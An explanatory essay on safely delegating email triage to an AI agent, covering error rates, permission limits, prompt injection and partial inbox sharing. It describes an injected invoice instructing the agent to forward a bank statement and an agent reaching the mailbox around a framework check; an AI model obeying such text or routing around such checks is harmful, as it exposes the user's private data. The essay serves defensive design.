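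Even a model that usually follows instructions will break some of them if it acts often enough. Shyamal Anadkat, a former OpenAI engineer, told Goldman that a system with 95% accuracy on single steps becomes chaotic over 20 steps. If the errors are independent, it gets all 20 right 36% of the time. A triage agent that discards 100 messages a day and follows a standing instruction 99.9% of the time still breaks it about 37 times a year.

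A limit is harder to bypass if the mail service enforces it than if the framework does, because the service applies it however the request arrives. The framework can refuse to pass on a request to delete, but an agent that can run other programs on Dana's computer may be able to reach her mailbox without going through that check. Some services may not offer the right permission, for example if they grant drafting and sending together, and then the framework has to block sending.

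Software can enforce only rules that it can check. It can count deletions and compare a recipient with a list of approved addresses, but it can't check whether Dana would regret losing a particular email. She still needs to give the agent instructions for questions like that, and audit its decisions to find out how often it gets them wrong. It makes sense to use software to prevent the mistakes she couldn't reverse and leave the rest to the agent's judgement.

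### Mail from strangers

Anyone who knows Dana's email address can write part of her agent's input. In a prompt injection attack, a sender includes text that the model treats as an instruction. An email that looks like an invoice might contain instructions to forward her latest bank statement to a certain address and then archive the invoice. The model receives Dana's instructions and the stranger's message as one stretch of text, and may follow the wrong part. Tom's Hardware mentions that readers also raised this danger with Yue.

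The delegation models treat the state of the world as random, but an attacker chooses the message most likely to make the agent fail. An error that would occur once in a million ordinary messages can occur every time the attacker writes. A good record on Dana's past mail is therefore weak evidence that the agent is safe from attack.

One defence is to narrow the agent's permissions as soon as it reads text from an untrusted source. Before reading the invoice, the agent might be able to search Dana's mail and send messages. Afterwards, it could only archive that invoice, put it in the summary or alert her. The attacker could still waste a few minutes of her time or get the invoice archived, but couldn't obtain the bank statement, because the agent could no longer forward anything.

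The narrower permissions have to last as long as the stranger's text can influence the agent. If the agent saves a note based on the invoice and reads it the next morning with full permissions, the attack may still succeed. Searching for earlier mail can bring in more untrusted text.

A triage agent regularly reads mail from strangers, so under this rule it would almost never have full permissions. Developers can work around this by splitting the work between two models. One model reads the message but has no tools, and can only return a label from a fixed list, such as "school notice" or "invoice". The other has the tools but receives only the label. A malicious message can still get the wrong label, but it can't pass on a new instruction. The agent is less useful this way, because the label "school notice" doesn't include the new pick-up time. To move the calendar entry, the agent would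 have to pass on the time in a strict format and ask Dana to confirm it.

### Sharing only part of an inbox

Developers can also limit what an assistant may read. Kokkalis and colleagues (2013) tried this with human assistants in *EmailValet*, an email program that let people hire remote assistants through an online marketplace to turn the tasks in their messages into a to-do list. Their rules shared only a limited, changing selection of their mail, and the program showed users what the assistant had done with each message.

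In a week-long field study, participants completed twice as many of their email tasks when they had a human assistant. They also became more comfortable sharing their mail during the week. This shows partial access can be useful, but comfort is a poor measure of safety, and a week is too short for most rare mistakes or abuses to appear. A human assistant also has a reputation to lose and is less likely than a language model to mistake a sentence in an invoice for an order from the employer.

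Limiting what an agent can read can also remove evidence it needs. If Dana shared only mail from her contacts, the agent would never receive a stranger's instructions, but it would also miss the school's message about Thursday, which would stay in her inbox until she looked.
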